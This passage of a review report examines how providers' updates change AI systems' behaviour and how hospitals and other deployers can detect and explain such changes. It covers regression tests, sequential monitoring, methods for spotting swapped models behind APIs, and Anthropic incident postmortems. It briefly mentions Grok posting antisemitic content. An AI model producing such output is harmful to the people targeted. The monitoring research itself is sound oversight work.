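| The information does not exist | Nobody kept the old version's grades | Keeping records before the update |
| The user cannot reach it | The provider's notes are in the IT department's files | Putting a notice on the triage screen |
| The user cannot use it | The notice describes a recalibrated decision threshold | Saying which patients' grades will differ |

Clearer release notes will not help if the IT department never shares them, and nobody can explain why a grade changed without records.

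### Showing old and new outputs together

Hatherley suggests developing "bi-factual" explanations of why two versions of a system treated similar patients differently. Software-generated explanations would only approximate the reasoning of both versions, and a plausible but wrong one could make users overconfident. Showing users what each version does, without explaining why, avoids this problem.

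Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested such comparisons with 280 people and a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants corrected the agent's moves and were then offered a version that better matched their corrections. Most saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. They did this five times and were told that updates could make the agent worse.

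How well people chose between the old and new versions depended heavily on which demonstration they saw. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. An update could look good on that board and do badly elsewhere. People who watched both versions on the board where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking staff whether a comparison was helpful would not reveal which kind works.

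This suggests that a hospital should show nurses the cases on which the two versions disagree most, instead of rerunning a familiar case. Solomon and colleagues could find the most revealing board because they had a formula for scoring every move. A hospital can find disagreements automatically, but someone qualified has to decide which grade is right. Participants were also judging the results of their own corrections, so they may have expected improvement more readily than a nurse would after a provider's update.

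### Running model reports

A provider could issue a short report with every update, listing new accuracy figures, changes in the training data and known weaknesses. Old reports go out of date. *The Moving Target* (2026), which audited open chat models across successive releases, found that scores on trustworthiness tests moved by an average of 8 percentage points between releases. It recommends that every reported score name the exact version tested and the test date.

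Hatherley doubts that reports would do much to reduce update opacity. They describe the model in general, so they may not help a nurse with a particular patient, and a provider that updates the model every other day could hardly keep them current. Reading them also adds to the workload of people who are already busy.

A report can also describe a change without mentioning what matters to users. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected political judgements from several chatbots over 30 days. On 27 September 2026, the French company Mistral renamed its chatbot's incognito mode "Temporary chat", and a separate "Think" option disappeared the next day. From the day of the renaming, the chatbot's comments on presidential actions were almost three times as long, and its average confidence rating fell from 4.05 to 2.92. Its answers also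 varied less between runs and were closer to those of other chatbots, so some users might have preferred them.

Mistral said in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new interface in phases from 14 September. A user who read the notes would have known that a change was coming, but not which day it would reach their account or that the chatbot would become more cautious.

### Making updates compatible

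Providers could reduce the need for explanations by keeping the error boundary close to where it was. Echterhoff and colleagues adapted this idea to language models by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of the new model. They trained the adapter to match the new model at tokens the adapter predicted correctly, and the old model at tokens it got wrong. This reduced negative flips, where the new model gets wrong what the old one got right, by up to 40%, for instance in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2.

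Echterhoff and colleagues also want providers to avoid replacing one wrong answer with another, because people learn to work around familiar mistakes. A nurse who knows that the assistant ranks dizzy patients too low will move them up. If the new version ranks them too high, her correction makes the error worse, but a compatibility score would not show the change.

Negative flips fell by 40% at best, so most remained, and Echterhoff and colleagues did not test whether users noticed the difference. Hatherley adds that compatibility tends to reduce the improvement that motivated the update. Compatibility is also hard to measure where experts disagree about the right answer, as they do about sepsis.

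A system's accuracy on the cases a particular user sees may matter more to that user than its average accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who specialises in facial moles. An update raises a system's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on facial moles to 60%. The researchers gave extra weight in retraining to the cases a particular user tends to see, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by around 20% on average. In one test on ten students' records, the method helped seven students and slightly hurt three. Using it in hospitals would require the provider to maintain a separate version for every customer.

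### Disclosing changes above a threshold

Telling users about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying them only when behaviour has moved far enough. The provider first lists measurements that matter for the system's use, such as accuracy and stability for different groups. It records them at deployment, *m*(t₀), and again after each update, *m*(t). Users get a notice if the distance between the two exceeds a chosen threshold ε:

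Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε

The distance can be as simple as the sum of the absolute differences. The rule covers updates too small to require a new assessment under the EU's AI Act but large enough to affect how people should use the system.

Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of an invented system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer them or wait. After eight months the provider retrains it because the hospitals' scanners have new firmware. Accuracy improves slightly overall, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Doctors would see a banner with the date of the update and the words "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour". Managers and auditors would get fuller records.

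This would solve the nurse's problem better than a general report, because she would know which patients to look at again. But the rule can detect the shift only if the provider was already measuring recommendations for older patients separately. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measurements and the threshold to be justified case by case, and say researchers still need to test how different notices affect users.

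Comparing every update with the original deployment can also miss large changes and trigger needless notices. Suppose the system recommends transfer for 30% of patients over 75 at deployment, and the threshold for a notice is 5 percentage points. If one update raises the figure to 34% and the next lowers it to 26%, neither triggers a notice, although staff have just seen a drop of 8 points. If an update instead raised the figure to 36% and it stayed there, every later update would trigger a notice, even one that changed nothing. Comparing each update with the previous one would avoid this, but it would miss a series of small changes in the same direction. A better baseline would be the behaviour that staff were last told about.

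## What deploying organisations know and check

No published study appears to have directly tested deployers' beliefs about when or why their AI systems change. Researchers could test these beliefs by asking a hospital or bank whether and why a particular system changed in a given month, then comparing the answer with the provider's records. Researchers have instead asked organisations which checks they carry out and how well they think they understand their AI. They have also interviewed people about failures they remember, and tracked how software developers react when a provider withdraws a model.

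This evidence is better on whether organisations have a procedure for checking their AI systems than on whether they notice changes, and there is very little on whether they explain those changes correctly. For example, a hospital might review its triage assistant's accuracy every month and notice that the assistant has become less accurate at grading dizzy patients. It may still blame an update to the assistant when the cause is a new checklist in the hospital's own records.

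### What hospitals report about their checks

In its yearly IT survey, the American Hospital Association (2026) asks US hospitals what share of their AI tools they have evaluated on their own data and who is accountable for evaluating them. It does not ask whether a vendor changed a model or how the hospital found out.

The 2024 survey results cover predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of sepsis. Of the hospitals that answered, 71% had such a system connected to their health records, up from 66% the year before. Most of these hospitals checked at least some of their models.

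| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Check all or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Do not know | 15% | 21% | 18% |

A hospital counts towards the 79% even if it checks only a few of its models, or checks them only once a year. The figures are therefore little help in judging how soon a hospital would notice a change.

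Since 79% of hospitals reported some monitoring after installation and 18% did not know, only about 3% said that they monitored none of their models. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, so in most hospitals that did not report monitoring, the person who was supposed to know most about the hospital's IT could not say whether anyone was doing it. Some departments may well have been monitoring models without telling this person. The true monitoring rates could also be lower than reported, because only about half of hospitals replied, and those with good procedures may have been more willing to do so.

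Nearly every hospital named someone as accountable for evaluating its models, and 74% named more than one person or body. Interviewees in the study by Owens and colleagues described maintenance work that no profession had claimed. These findings can both be true, because a committee can be accountable for a model without anyone having the job of looking at its output each week.

KLAS Research and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a health system in Pittsburgh, surveyed 25 health-system executives in 2026. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 92% of their organisations evaluated other firms' AI before deploying it. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor, while others ran a limited pilot or compared the AI's output with a person's. Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing such products. The sample is so small that, even if the researchers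 had picked the executives at random, 11 out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 63%.

For checking updates, a permanent test environment matters more than the initial evaluation, because it lets a hospital run old cases through a new version after the pilot has ended and the product has gone live. Some executives said validation was difficult when the AI was embedded in a vendor's platform. This arrangement is common. In 2024, 80% of the hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from the developer of their record software.

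### How failures come to light

Most of the people Owens and colleagues interviewed could describe a specific failure, and nearly all of these failures had been discovered by chance or through an improvised check. The laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months was found this way. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical centre recalled that nobody had been monitoring anything about five years earlier, so the centre started by checking each tool at least once a year. If changes happen at random times, a yearly check finds them six months late on average.

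Some organisations have dashboards that track whether a model's predictions have drifted beyond a set threshold. One informaticist said that predictions always drift, partly because people work differently on Mondays and Fridays, and that the team usually tried retraining the model when drift exceeded the threshold. Deployers that rent their model usually cannot retrain it, and those that can may restore accuracy without learning what went wrong.

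In radiology, Chow and colleagues found that the most common way to monitor AI was to manually compare its results in past cases with the radiologists' reports. They cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's. Some departments ask staff to record cases where the AI looks wrong, but this adds to their workload and they do it inconsistently. Many radiologists may not know what monitoring the rules require. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* cites a European survey in which only 29% of those who had deployed AI devices considered themselves familiar with the relevant rules.

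Staff can also think a system has changed when it has not. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers kept only votes on models with fixed versions, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

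The models' rankings held steady, however. Throughout the 2024 period, the stronger model in each pair won about the same share of the votes that picked a winner. The same voters also became harsher over time, so newcomers with higher standards cannot explain the whole rise. Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as better models came out. They controlled for the questions' language, type and difficulty but did not have their text, so they could not completely rule out that people were asking harder questions.

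These were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the models are now old. Still, a hospital should be wary of treating a general feeling that "it's got worse" as evidence of an update. The nurses' complaint about dizzy patients is better evidence because it describes a change in a particular direction for a particular group, which rising standards would not explain.

### When a provider withdraws a model

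Retirement should be the easiest kind of change to notice, because the provider announces it and usually gives a date. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined how open-source projects respond by searching GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) that replaced models or services withdrawn by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 matched an official retirement, and 3,933 concerned one that had already taken effect.

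Two graduate researchers then independently read 300 of the matched commits, 50 from before and 50 from after the shutdown date for each provider. They agreed closely on most questions and judged 62% of the commits to be migrations away from a retired model. The others included updates to documentation and lists of models. These false matches were more common before shutdown, and adjusting for them raised Kim's estimate of the share of migrations made after shutdown from 72% to 82%.

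Kim writes in the abstract that these applications had already started failing, but the researchers' classification of the migrations does not support this. They classed 40% of genuine migrations made after shutdown as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying up. Repairs after shutdown therefore made up about a third of all migrations (0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 0.33). The true figure would be higher if some developers fixed a fault without mentioning it. But the search may have favoured late repairs, because one of Kim's search terms was "model_not_found", an error developers tend to see once a model has gone. Projects that never replaced the model are not in the sample.

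| Provider | Typical notice | Migrations made after shutdown | Breakage in genuine migrations after shutdown | Breakage in genuine migrations before shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 to 114 days | 89% | 63% | 42% |
| OpenAI | About six months, with one notice of a year | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Google | An "earliest" date, which could move | 64% | 29% | 33% |

Kim attributes much of the difference to notice periods. In the statistical model, doubling the notice multiplies the odds of migrating late by about 0.39. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots, only about 13% of migrations came after shutdown. The share was 97% for an OpenAI model with six months' notice and 98% for an Anthropic model with 114 days' notice. But replacing the Assistants API also meant rewriting code instead of just changing a model's name, which may have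 encouraged developers to plan. Longer notice probably helps, but the Assistants API accounts for much of the contrast.

An announcement also has to reach someone who can act on it. Several developers learned of a retirement from an error message, and Kim points out that a provider's email may go to a contractor who created the account and has since left. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) recommends that deployers start a new audit when they receive a retirement notice, instead of leaving the notice to the IT department.

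In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, or 8%, the researchers found a silent failure. The application's code caught the error from the missing model and returned what looked like normal output, such as an apology or an empty result. One dog-breed identification program answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A triage assistant with the same flaw might grade every patient "standard", which nurses would probably notice quickly. But an assistant that only drafts discharge letters could return blanks for weeks before anyone noticed the pattern. The 8% covers only silent failures that someone eventually found and fixed, so the true rate may be higher.

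Experience did not seem to make developers more likely to migrate before a shutdown. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations came after shutdown, both the first time and on later occasions. With so few projects, Kim can rule out only a large improvement. Developers did act sooner after later shutdowns, at a median of 22 days instead of 45.

Most developers also replaced the model without any sign of checking how the new one behaved. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned an evaluation or tests, and 11% of the code changes added a line for testing or evaluation. Some developers will have tested by hand, and many of these projects are far less critical than hospital software. Even so, a firm that supplies hospitals could change its product's behaviour in this way while believing it had only updated a model name.

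### From noticing a change to explaining it

Deployers sometimes rely on an outside assessor to certify that a system works as it should. For *AI Impermanence* (2025), Brecker, Lins and colleagues asked 26 experts (14 technical specialists, 8 researchers and 4 assessors) why systems that change are hard to certify. They held the interviews between August and November 2022.

Certificates traditionally remain valid for a fixed period unless the product changes substantially. Under EU data protection law, for instance, a certificate can last three years, with yearly checks. The experts objected that an AI system can fail without changing. Brecker and colleagues give the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery company. The accuracy of its system for predicting which products were in stock or could replace missing ones dropped from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed people's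 shopping. Asked about testing for such events in advance, one consultant said, "we hope and pray". Assessors cannot do this, because the data do not exist yet.

Assessors find it hard to tell wanted changes in a system from unwanted ones. Retraining is meant to change the system's behaviour, but nobody can fully predict which new data will change it or how. Retraining may also bring back a bias that developers had removed, for example through another variable that carries the same information. Assessors often have to work backwards from the outputs, and a change in one place can mean reassessing the whole system. Some organisations avoid this by not retraining, which keeps the system as the assessor approved it but leaves it exposed to dataset shift.

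One of the experts described how easily people settle on the wrong explanation. Developers had trained a system to detect certain illnesses from the way people walk, and it did well in tests. When it later performed badly for one person, they first suspected the device that was sending the data, but the person had a rare illness that affected their movement in a way the system had never encountered. The developers made this mistake even though they had far more access to the system than most deployers do.

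These interviews ended in the month ChatGPT was released, and much of what the experts said concerns systems that learn continuously or that an organisation retrains on its own data. Language model providers more often release separate versions, which are easier to certify if the deployer knows which version it has. But a deployer that rents a model usually cannot inspect the training data, so working backwards from the outputs is even harder.

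Financial firms also report having procedures for AI more often than fully understanding it. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, surveyed 118 firms. Among firms using AI, 84% had a person accountable for it and 81% used some method of explaining its outputs. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, only 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, while 46% reported partial understanding. Firms said they understood other companies' models less well than their own.

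Like other self-ratings, the 34% may be too high. The question was also about the technology in general, and a firm could understand how its fraud detector works without knowing that the provider updated it last week. The Bank of England and the FCA opened a new survey in 2026. Results were expected by the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*.

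Even specialists who detect a change from outside may not learn what changed. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly. A hospital with a large contract might get a fuller answer by asking, but few providers publish notes on changed behaviour.

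### Which organisations are better placed

US hospitals that belong to a larger system check their models much more often than independent ones. In the 2024 results, this gap was wider than the gap between small and large hospitals.

| Hospitals that check all or most of their predictive models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Evaluation or monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
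| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| More than 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Use the market-leading record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Use other record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

A hospital system can employ one team to evaluate a model for all its hospitals, which is probably the main reason for the gap. It can also compare its hospitals with each other. If dizzy patients start getting lower priority at all ten of a system's hospitals in the same week, the cause is more likely to be an update than a separate change in the patients at each hospital. An independent hospital can make this comparison only if other hospitals share their data.

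The difference between users of the leading record software and other hospitals is harder to interpret. The leading vendor may provide better evaluation tools, or its customers may be larger and richer. The figures also group hospitals by who supplied their record software, not by who built each model, and many hospitals use models from more than one source. Of those using predictive AI, 52% had models from another outside developer and 50% had built some themselves.

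The high figures for for-profit hospitals may reflect the decisions of a few large chains. Among for-profit hospitals using predictive AI, the share that reported having their own models fell from 83% to 43% between 2023 and 2024. So many hospitals are unlikely to have abandoned them independently in a year.

Organisations that build their own AI systems can more easily explain changes in behaviour because they decide when to update the systems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, that has released 17 algorithms into its radiology practice and has recently put more effort into monitoring them. If an algorithm starts behaving differently, the team can check its own records for an update before looking for a change in the scanners or patients.

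A deployer that buys its AI can get some of this advantage if the developer says what kind of change it has made. In the mammography programme described in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, updates that altered the model's architecture led to a full retest of its accuracy, but this was considered unnecessary when the developer had only corrected errors in the code. Skipping the retest saves work but is risky. xAI, for example, blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a code update.

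Keeping a dated record of changes also helps, though it may not be enough to identify a cause. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. The firm uses models from an outside vendor but maintains the software that connects them. Its log shows three updates that could have affected Zara's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. The vendor also launched new models on 23 April, 7 July and 9 July, but micro1 was requesting models by fixed version names and did not switch to the new ones. If someone had noticed odd interviews on 10 July, the log would have given them good reason to doubt that the 9 July launch was the cause, but it could not have ruled out an unannounced update to a model that kept the same version name.

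The log is less helpful for the firm's own updates. On 12 April, micro1 introduced a new voice model, rewrote the code that selects how Zara speaks and made large changes to the prompt. If interviews changed that day, the firm would know when and have a short list of possible causes, but it would have to test each update separately to find out which was responsible.

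## How a deployer can test whether behaviour has changed

Software engineers would call rerunning January's arrival notes in March a regression test, because it looks for regressions, which are cases that worked before a change and fail after it. With ordinary software, one failed case usually means that the change introduced a fault. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that language models need a different rule. They used five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to identify toxic comments and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Overall, 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong, too many for a team to investigate one by one.

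### Setting up the test

The hospital first chooses a fixed set of cases. Clinicians remove the names, agree on the right grade for each note before they see the assistant's, and sort the notes by type, such as chest pain, injured children and dizzy older patients. An update can affect some types much more than others. On one of the two datasets that Ma and colleagues used, 90% of the regressions were toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the data. The set should also include easy cases, because in 63.8% of regressions the model had previously given the same answer in all 20 runs.

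An engineer then submits each note several times, each time in a new conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The engineer logs the date, the model name requested, the name the API returned, the system prompt version and the full answer. The prompt version matters because the same model update can help one prompt and hurt another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on online comments fell 9.6 percentage points with the simplest prompt but rose about 4 points with a prompt that included two examples. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend keeping prompts under version control and retesting them at every model change.

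The hospital can also run the whole test twice on the old version, on different days, to measure how much the results vary when nobody has knowingly changed anything. It can then set its threshold for investigating above that level. It should set the threshold before the update, because people who have already seen the new version's results may choose one that confirms what they suspect. For example, it might investigate if the share of correct grades for any type of patient falls by at least 10 percentage points and chance would produce such a fall less than once in a hundred tests.

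### Nine right out of ten, then six

Suppose the assistant graded one dizzy patient correctly in 9 runs out of 10 before an update and in 6 out of 10 after it. Chance could easily explain even a drop this large.

Fisher's exact test measures how easily. The two versions gave 20 answers between them, 5 of them wrong. If the update made no difference, those 5 wrong answers could have fallen anywhere among the 20. There are 15,504 ways to place them, and 4,704 of these split them at least as unevenly as 1 and 4. The probability of a split this uneven, called the p-value, is therefore

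p = 4,704 ÷ 15,504 ≈ 0.30

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real. If the success rates stayed the same over more runs, the evidence would be much stronger.

| Runs on each version | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 18 | 12 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 27 | 18 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 45 | 30 | 0.001 |

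The first row shows the most common kind of evidence, in which a nurse remembers a right answer and has just seen a wrong one. Even if nothing changed, an assistant that gets a case right 90% of the time would give a right answer followed by a wrong one in 9% of pairs of answers (0.9 × 0.1).

Testing many cases increases the number of false alarms. If the hospital tests 300 cases separately and flags every case with a p-value below 0.05, it can expect up to 15 false alarms from an unchanged system. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *k* with 0.05 × *k* ÷ 300. A case with a p-value of 0.001 would not be flagged on its own, because the limit for the first position is about 0.00017. It would be flagged if five other cases had even smaller p-values,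 because the limit for the sixth position is 0.001.

But testing many cases can also strengthen weak evidence. If twelve dizzy patients each went from 9 correct runs out of 10 to 6, the totals would be 108 and 72 out of 120, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million. The hospital could be confident that the assistant had got worse on those twelve notes. How far that conclusion applied to dizzy patients in general would depend on how typical the twelve were.

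### Gains and losses behind one average

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran this kind of test on three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). They used 500 questions on graduate-level knowledge from SuperGPQA, 100 from a hard set of olympiad mathematics problems, and 300 from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. They asked each model every question 50 times in July and August 2026, collecting 135,000 answers.

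They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant under Fisher's test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. To check how often a question would meet both criteria by chance, they shuffled the answers between the two versions 1,000 times for each comparison. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question met both.

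| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
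| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. In six, the average rose, so a deployer that looked only at the average would have approved the update without learning that performance had got worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. A breakdown by subject suggests who might be affected. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, the overall knowledge score rose 2.3 points while the score on the 57 medical questions fell 3.2 points.

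The size of a measured change also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol did 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points worse when the scorer ignored small formatting differences. The full drop would affect a hospital whose software rejects a grade with a stray full stop, but nurses who read the grades themselves would hardly notice it.

Xu and Wu then drew one answer per question from each model, as a hurried tester might. Only 87 of the 202 reliable losses appeared as a change from right to wrong. The result did not change in 105 of them and went from wrong to right in 10. The test also produced many false leads, since only about half of the 175 right-to-wrong changes were reliable losses.

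The percentages are probably higher than most deployers would see, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models often gave mixed results and rejected several well-known benchmarks on which the answers hardly varied. They also tested each model in a separate phase and did not repeat any phase, so shuffling the answers could not reveal week-to-week differences caused by OpenAI's servers.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier study of small open models, found more turnover, with 21% and 28% of questions changing reliably in two updates, but it used a looser standard. It ran each question 10 times and applied one margin of error to all questions, including the many that the models always got right or always got wrong. That margin is too small for questions with mixed results, which vary much more by chance. For the study's pair of Llama models, a fall from 9 correct answers to 6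 would have counted as a reliable change.

### Repeating the test without crying wolf

A hospital worried about unannounced updates has to keep repeating the test, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. If it tests weekly and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found that the common practice of rechecking a rolling average whenever a new result arrives raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

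Li uses a method that works like a gambler's account with a starting balance of $1. Before each new result, the monitoring program bets part of the balance that behaviour has changed, at odds that would be fair if it had not. If nothing has changed, the balance does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks it. The hospital can therefore check every day and raise the alarm only at $20.

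Stricter control of false alarms usually makes detection slower, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem of monitoring. The delay also depends on the size of the change. In a simulation in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a service sent 30% of requests to a substitute. When the substitute was a model of a different size from the same family, a betting test caught it after about 28 queries on average. When the only difference was the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, the test caught it within 200 queries less than 1% of the time. A month without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that no small change has occurred.

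An assistant that writes discharge letters is harder to monitor than one that gives grades, because someone has to judge the letters. Many companies use a second language model for this, and its provider may update it too. A drop in scores could then mean that the letters got worse or that the judge became stricter. Li proposes having people score a fixed set of old letters, then regularly having the AI judge score the same set. The letters never change, so if the judge's scores for them change, the judge has changed. In Li's experiments, the judge was switched from one Gemini model to another, and this method identified the change of judge in all 60 runs.

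### Detecting a swapped model from outside

Regression testing needs test cases and correct answers. Researchers have also developed much cheaper methods that only check whether the model behind an API has changed.

One uses the probabilities that a model computes for its next token. Chauvin and colleagues, whose hourly monitoring turned up 37 suspected changes, sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers averaged several and computed

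S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They then shuffled the readings between the before and after groups many times to see how often chance produced an *S* as large. In tests on small open models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

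Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes from the text of the replies alone. They look for short inputs for which two tokens are tied as the most likely output, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time. They send five such inputs three times each. If a tie is exact and still holds, all three replies will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five inputs only about once in a thousand checks (0.25^5).

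This method found eight lasting changes across 53 commercial endpoints in 23 days. The changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. About a fifth of the endpoints in a wider search had no usable inputs.

Other methods test whether the provider is serving the model it advertises. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API's answers with those of an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own computer. But honest hosts add their own system prompts and settings, which also change the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by measuring how unlikely the advertised model would be to give each answer, adjusting for any shift that affects all the answers, and counting the few that still stand out. When a host swapped 10% of answers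 for another model's, this method detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It never detected the swap in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. In the same paper's comparison, an adapted version of the test by Zhu and colleagues detected none of the 10% swaps it was tried on.

*KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge, where models differ most. It flagged all 155 model swaps that would have saved a provider money.

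For the first two methods in the table, detection is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the other methods, it is the chance of catching a change.

| Method | What the deployer needs | Cost | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them | $0.14 a year, hourly | 0.92 | Depends on the threshold |
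| Tied inputs | Text replies at the lowest temperature | $2.20 a year, hourly | 0.90 | Depends on the threshold |
| *API-TAIL* | The model's weights and a powerful graphics card | Under $0.16 per audit in API charges | 33% to 100% for the main substitutes at 10% | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |
| *KBF* | Reference answers from the real model | At most $0.24 per audit | 155 of 155 full swaps | 0 of 16, later 0 of 28 |

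The false-alarm figures for *KBF* come from few trials, and even 44 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of almost 7%. *API-TAIL* requires the model's weights, so a hospital could not use it on a closed model. The hospital also could not easily use the first two methods, because its staff submit notes to the triage product and have no direct access to the API inside it. The firm that built the product could use them if its contract with the model provider allows such tests.

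The first two methods are best used to decide when to run a regression test, because they react to almost any lasting difference, including new graphics cards or a retraining step whose effects no nurse would notice. *You've Changed* (2025), which compares linguistic features of ordinary output from different dates, suggests that developers could share the cost by pooling their data in community-run observatories.

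### When the complaints were right

Providers have far more data than any deployer, and they still miss changes. In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic's April 2026 post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes a similar failure.

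| Period | What had changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August 2025 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for longer texts | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user |
| 25 August to 2 September 2025 | A faulty server setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| Late August to mid-September 2025 | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | The most likely token sometimes dropped out |
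| 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Users found it less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April 2026 | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| 16 to 20 April 2026 | A new system prompt instruction limited the length of answers | Worse code |

The routing fault of August 2025 initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. An average would have hidden the early stage. Suppose the right servers answered 90% of test questions correctly and the wrong ones 60%. Overall accuracy would have fallen to 89.8% at first and to 85.2% at the peak. To have an 80% chance of detecting the initial drop, a tester would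 need about 250,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it, compared with about 740 of each for the drop at the peak. But once a user had reached a wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too, so some users saw a far larger decline than the average.

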